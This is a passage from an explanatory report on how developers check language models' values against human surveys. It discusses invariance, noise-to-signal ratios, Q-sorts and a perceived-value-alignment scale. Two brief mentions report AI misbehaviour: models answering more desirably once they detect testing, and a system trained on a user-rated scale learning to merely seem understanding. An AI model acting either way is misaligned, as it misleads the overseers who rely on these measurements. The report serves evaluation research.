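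| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.15 |

Using the survey score unchanged is better than using the default only if the biases are smaller than the real differences. In both rows, moving part of the way from the default towards the survey score is better than using either one. The best fraction to move is the variance of the real differences divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the bias, which is 74% in the first row and 41% in the second.

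So imperfect data are worth using, but developers need to know roughly how imperfect they are. Invariance tests and follow-up questions about what people meant can give a rough estimate of the bias, although both can miss an error that affects every question. Developers can also work out how large the bias would have to be to change each decision. In the example of privacy and fairness, an error of just over 0.10 points in one population would change it. A developer who can't rule out an error that small could treat the two principles as tied, and train the model to explain the conflict or ask the user which matters more.

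## Checking a language model against a human value survey

Developers often check whether a model matches people's values by giving it a questionnaire written for people. Wightman and colleagues, for example, asked each model questions from the European Social Survey 20 times and compared its answers with those of 50,116 people. This method treats the model as one more group of respondents. If the questions don't measure the same thing in the model as in people, similar answers may not mean similar values.

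### Equal answers, different structure

Suppose a survey has two questions about privacy, each answered from 1 to 5. Half of the people answer 2 to both, and half answer 4 to both. A model takes the survey many times, answering 2 and then 4 half the time, and 4 and then 2 the other half. On each question, the model and the people give the same share of 2s and 4s, so any score that compares them one question at a time will show a perfect match. But the people's answers to the two questions correlate at 1, and the model's at −1. A general concern about privacy could explain the people's answers, but not the model's.

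A model can also match human averages by accident. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) note in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that people's average scores on a standard personality test lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale. If the scoring reverses half of the statements, a model that strongly agrees with everything gets 5 on one half and 1 on the other, so its average is 3, which is within the human range.

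Sühr and colleagues gave this test 100 times to a 2023 version of GPT-4 and compared its loadings with people's. They had to leave out 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time. One statement, about being inventive, is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Its loading was 0.60 among people and 0.25 for GPT-4, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation in people's answers to it and 6% of the variation in GPT-4's.

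Factor loadings in a human survey are calculated from differences between people. Repeated runs of one model differ because it picks its words partly at random, and that randomness need not resemble a difference in values. Researchers can compare different models instead. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compared 50 models on 45 questionnaires and found that a single dimension dominated the differences between them. If the same is true of AI principles, privacy and fairness might be separate constructs among people but not among models.

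A third option is to tell the model which values to adopt. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) found that how closely a model's answers matched human value structure depended on the prompt, and that one method of this kind produced a good match. In *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), simulated populations reproduced the circular arrangement in Schwartz's theory, and the correlations between their values were close to those found in people for every model tested. These results are encouraging for simulating surveys, but they don't show that a model's answers have this structure without an assigned value, and the models could have learned the pattern from texts about people.

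### Close averages in the World Values Survey

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared four small models with human respondents in two ways. The models answered 143 questions from the World Values Survey in English, German and Czech. Libovický rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1, then calculated the average squared difference between each model's answers and a country's average answers. He also calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, both across people in a country and across a model's runs, and measured how much the two sets of correlations differed.

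| Comparison | Squared difference in answers | Distance between correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral and the United States | 0.022 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3 and the United States | 0.059 | 1.29 |
| Pairs of countries | 0.009 to 0.069 | 0.64 to 0.95 |

Mistral's answers were about as close to American averages as those of another Western country, but the correlations between its answers to different questions were much further from the American ones than any country's were. Its correlations were also too strong. For example, people who want a larger role for religion may tend to think that mothers of young children should stay at home, but there are many exceptions, and a stronger correlation means fewer of them.

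Each model answered all the questions in a single conversation, so it could see its earlier answers, which may have made it more consistent. Chance may also have increased the distances if the models' correlations were based on far fewer runs than the 1,200 or more people surveyed in each country.

These results come from sampling among likely words, and the method of choosing words also affected them. When Mistral always generated the most likely next word instead, its squared difference from the United States rose to 0.188, well above the 0.069 between Germany and Iran. Libovický found that a stable estimate needs about 100 runs, while most earlier studies used one to ten.

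### Noise compared with differences between models

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested whether models' answers are stable enough to interpret. They gave 12 models ten items from the Integrated Values Survey, on subjects such as happiness, trust, God and abortion. They then placed the models on a map of cultural values based on 88 countries. The map's axes run from survival to self-expression and from traditional to secular values.

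Each model answered every item under 30 prompts, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the human respondent it should imagine being. It also answered ten times under one fixed prompt, to measure variation across random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. For each model and item, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

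NSR = (*s* + *p*) / *d*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the model's answers across seeds, *p* is the standard deviation across prompts, and *d* is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. Above 1, the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

Three of the 120 model-item pairs had no ratio because the model refused to answer. Of the other 117, 49 (42%) had a ratio above 1 and 14 had a ratio above 2. The median was 0.87, and the highest was 5.56, for the Arabic-focused model AceGPT on abortion. Models varied widely, as these five show.

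| Model | Median ratio | Items with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries, but Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. With neutral prompts, all ten models that had a position on the map were on the self-expression side. The finding that models lean towards Western values therefore seems better supported than any claim about which country a particular model resembles. However, all the prompts were in English, even for models built for Chinese or Arabic speakers.

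The 42% is not a good estimate for today's leading models. Nine of the 12 models tested have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most recent of the large models tested, may be too low, because Nguyen and Ahmad ran it at settings that produced no variation across seeds.

The formula also affects how many pairs fail. Suppose *s* is 0.8, *p* is 1.2 and *d* is 1.6. Adding *s* and *p* gives a ratio of 2.0 / 1.6 = 1.25. If the two kinds of noise are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(0.8² + 1.2²), or about 1.44, and the ratio falls to 0.90. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as an upper limit on the noise. The ratio also depends on the other models. If all 12 gave nearly the same answer to an item, even slight noise would produce a high ratio.

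A low ratio shows only that a model's answers are reliable, meaning consistent, which is necessary but not sufficient for validity. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Phi3-Mini consistently gave the highest rating, 10, when asked how justifiable homosexuality is. That could reflect an attitude that also shapes their advice, or only a learned response to questions on the subject. The ratio can't distinguish these possibilities, and its calculation doesn't use human answers.

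### Stability, extrapolation and steering

Larger models have had similar problems. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between 15 countries. People's answers also depend on the format, so a fairer comparison would include a human survey with the same changes.

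Khan and colleagues examined whether a match on some values predicts a match on others. They had models answer as people from 65 countries and grouped the countries by six cultural dimensions. When they used only a few of the dimensions, the groups matched the six-dimension groups barely better than chance. The same happened with people's own answers, so the problem isn't specific to models. So a model that matches Japanese opinion on privacy may still be wrong about Japanese opinion on fairness.

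Steering models by asking them to answer as people from a particular country also worked poorly. In Khan and colleagues' tests, the average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the distance between countries. Optimising the prompt with half of the questions and their human answers reduced this ratio to 1.94. The human answers appear to be national averages, which a model can't match exactly if it has to choose one of four options. By a rough calculation, this limitation alone could produce a ratio of at most about 1.2. That doesn't explain the average result, but the best single model's ratio of 1.38 was not far above 1.2.

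When a survey offers no neutral option, a language model's indifference may look like a ranking. Earlier researchers had concluded from forced choices that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they forced a choice, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Those answers could reflect indifference or a learned way of avoiding the question. Khan and colleagues recommend more robustness checks and don't consider such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

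More capable models may not be easier to survey. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites research in which models' answers became up to 1.2 standard deviations more socially desirable as a questionnaire went on. This seemed to happen when models detected that they were being tested, and the effect was larger in more capable models.

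### Ranking the same statements

A Q-sort gives people and models the same ranking task. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, 35 people from 22 countries placed 140 moral statements in nine columns, from highest to lowest priority. The task was forced-choice, as everyone had to put exactly eight statements in the top column, 12 in the next and so on. Twelve models ranked the same statements, and a program divided each ranking into columns of the same sizes. Each model ranked the statements ten times at each of two randomness settings, which produced 240 sorts in total.

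The human sorts formed three viewpoints, which the researchers named empathic protection (22 people), civic decency (8) and liberty and accountability (5). They then compared how the statements related to one another in these viewpoints and in each model's repeated sorts. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the highest score was 0.372, for GPT-5.1. On a second measure, the highest score was 0.176, for DeepSeek-V3.

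These scores may make the models look less human than they are, because they compare structure that comes from differences between human viewpoints with structure that comes from random variation between a model's runs. A model could share the priorities of one human group and still score poorly. Two Qwen models gave the same ranking every time, so they had no variation to analyse and no score. A simpler measure, the correlation between a model's average ranking and the closest human viewpoint, had a median of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33. These low correlations are better evidence that the priorities differ, although ranking 140 statements at once may also have been too difficult for some models.

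GPT-5.1's rankings depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Its average rankings under different wordings correlated at 0.10 at one randomness setting and 0.30 at the other. Each average combined three rankings, and single rankings under the same wording correlated at about 0.48. If wording made no difference, the averages should have correlated at about (3 × 0.48) / (1 + 2 × 0.48), or 0.73.

Before using the Q-sort to compare countries, researchers would need to translate the statements and check how people understand them. They would also need enough people in each country to see whether the same viewpoints appear there, since the current sample averages fewer than two participants per country.

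### Asking people to judge the model

Researchers can instead ask people whether a system's behaviour reflects their values. Because only people answer these questions, the questions have to measure the same thing across different groups of people, but not in a model.

In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) developed the Perceived Value Alignment Scale. They collected 1,429 items from earlier questionnaires and reduced them to 106 with the help of seven experts. Then 607 users each rated a system in one of six scenarios, such as a household robot or a travel assistant. The answers formed two factors. Value understanding is whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the user, with statements such as "can put itself in my shoes". Value manifestation is whether its actions fit the user's wishes, with statements such as "led me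 away from what I wanted".

The final 13 items fitted this structure well in a new sample of 259 users (CFI .969, RMSEA .058), and Cronbach's alpha was about 0.9 for each factor. But all eight understanding items are positive statements and all five manifestation items are negative. As with the Chinese translation of ATTARI-12, a tendency to agree with any statement could help separate the factors. Adding negative items about understanding and positive ones about manifestation would test this.

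The scale may also partly measure competence. Hegemann and colleagues compared a travel assistant that planned a trip to London, England, with one that confused it with London, Ontario. Manifestation scores differed by 0.96 standard deviations, although the second assistant had made a mistake about geography and price, not shown different values. Manifestation also correlated at 0.67 with trust in a system's reliability and competence. A better test would compare two equally competent assistants, one that prioritizes the user's privacy and one that prioritizes convenience.

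The participants were all English speakers from the United States and the United Kingdom, and they judged videos and transcripts instead of systems they had used. Before comparing scores across countries, researchers would need to translate the scale, interview people about what the items mean to them, and test whether its loadings and intercepts match across countries. Saying that a system "understands things as a human would" might be praise in one country and a complaint in another. If everyone saw the same recorded interactions, differences in the system's behaviour could not explain different ratings. Comparing two models within one country is less demanding, because the same population judges both.

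Hegemann and colleagues warn that a system trained to raise its score may learn to seem understanding, and they recommend also measuring behaviour in ways that don't depend on the user's impression. In the home-care example, researchers could ask people in each country how they would divide the 100 hours between Ines and Omar, then check how the model divides the hours when it acts on those people's behalf.
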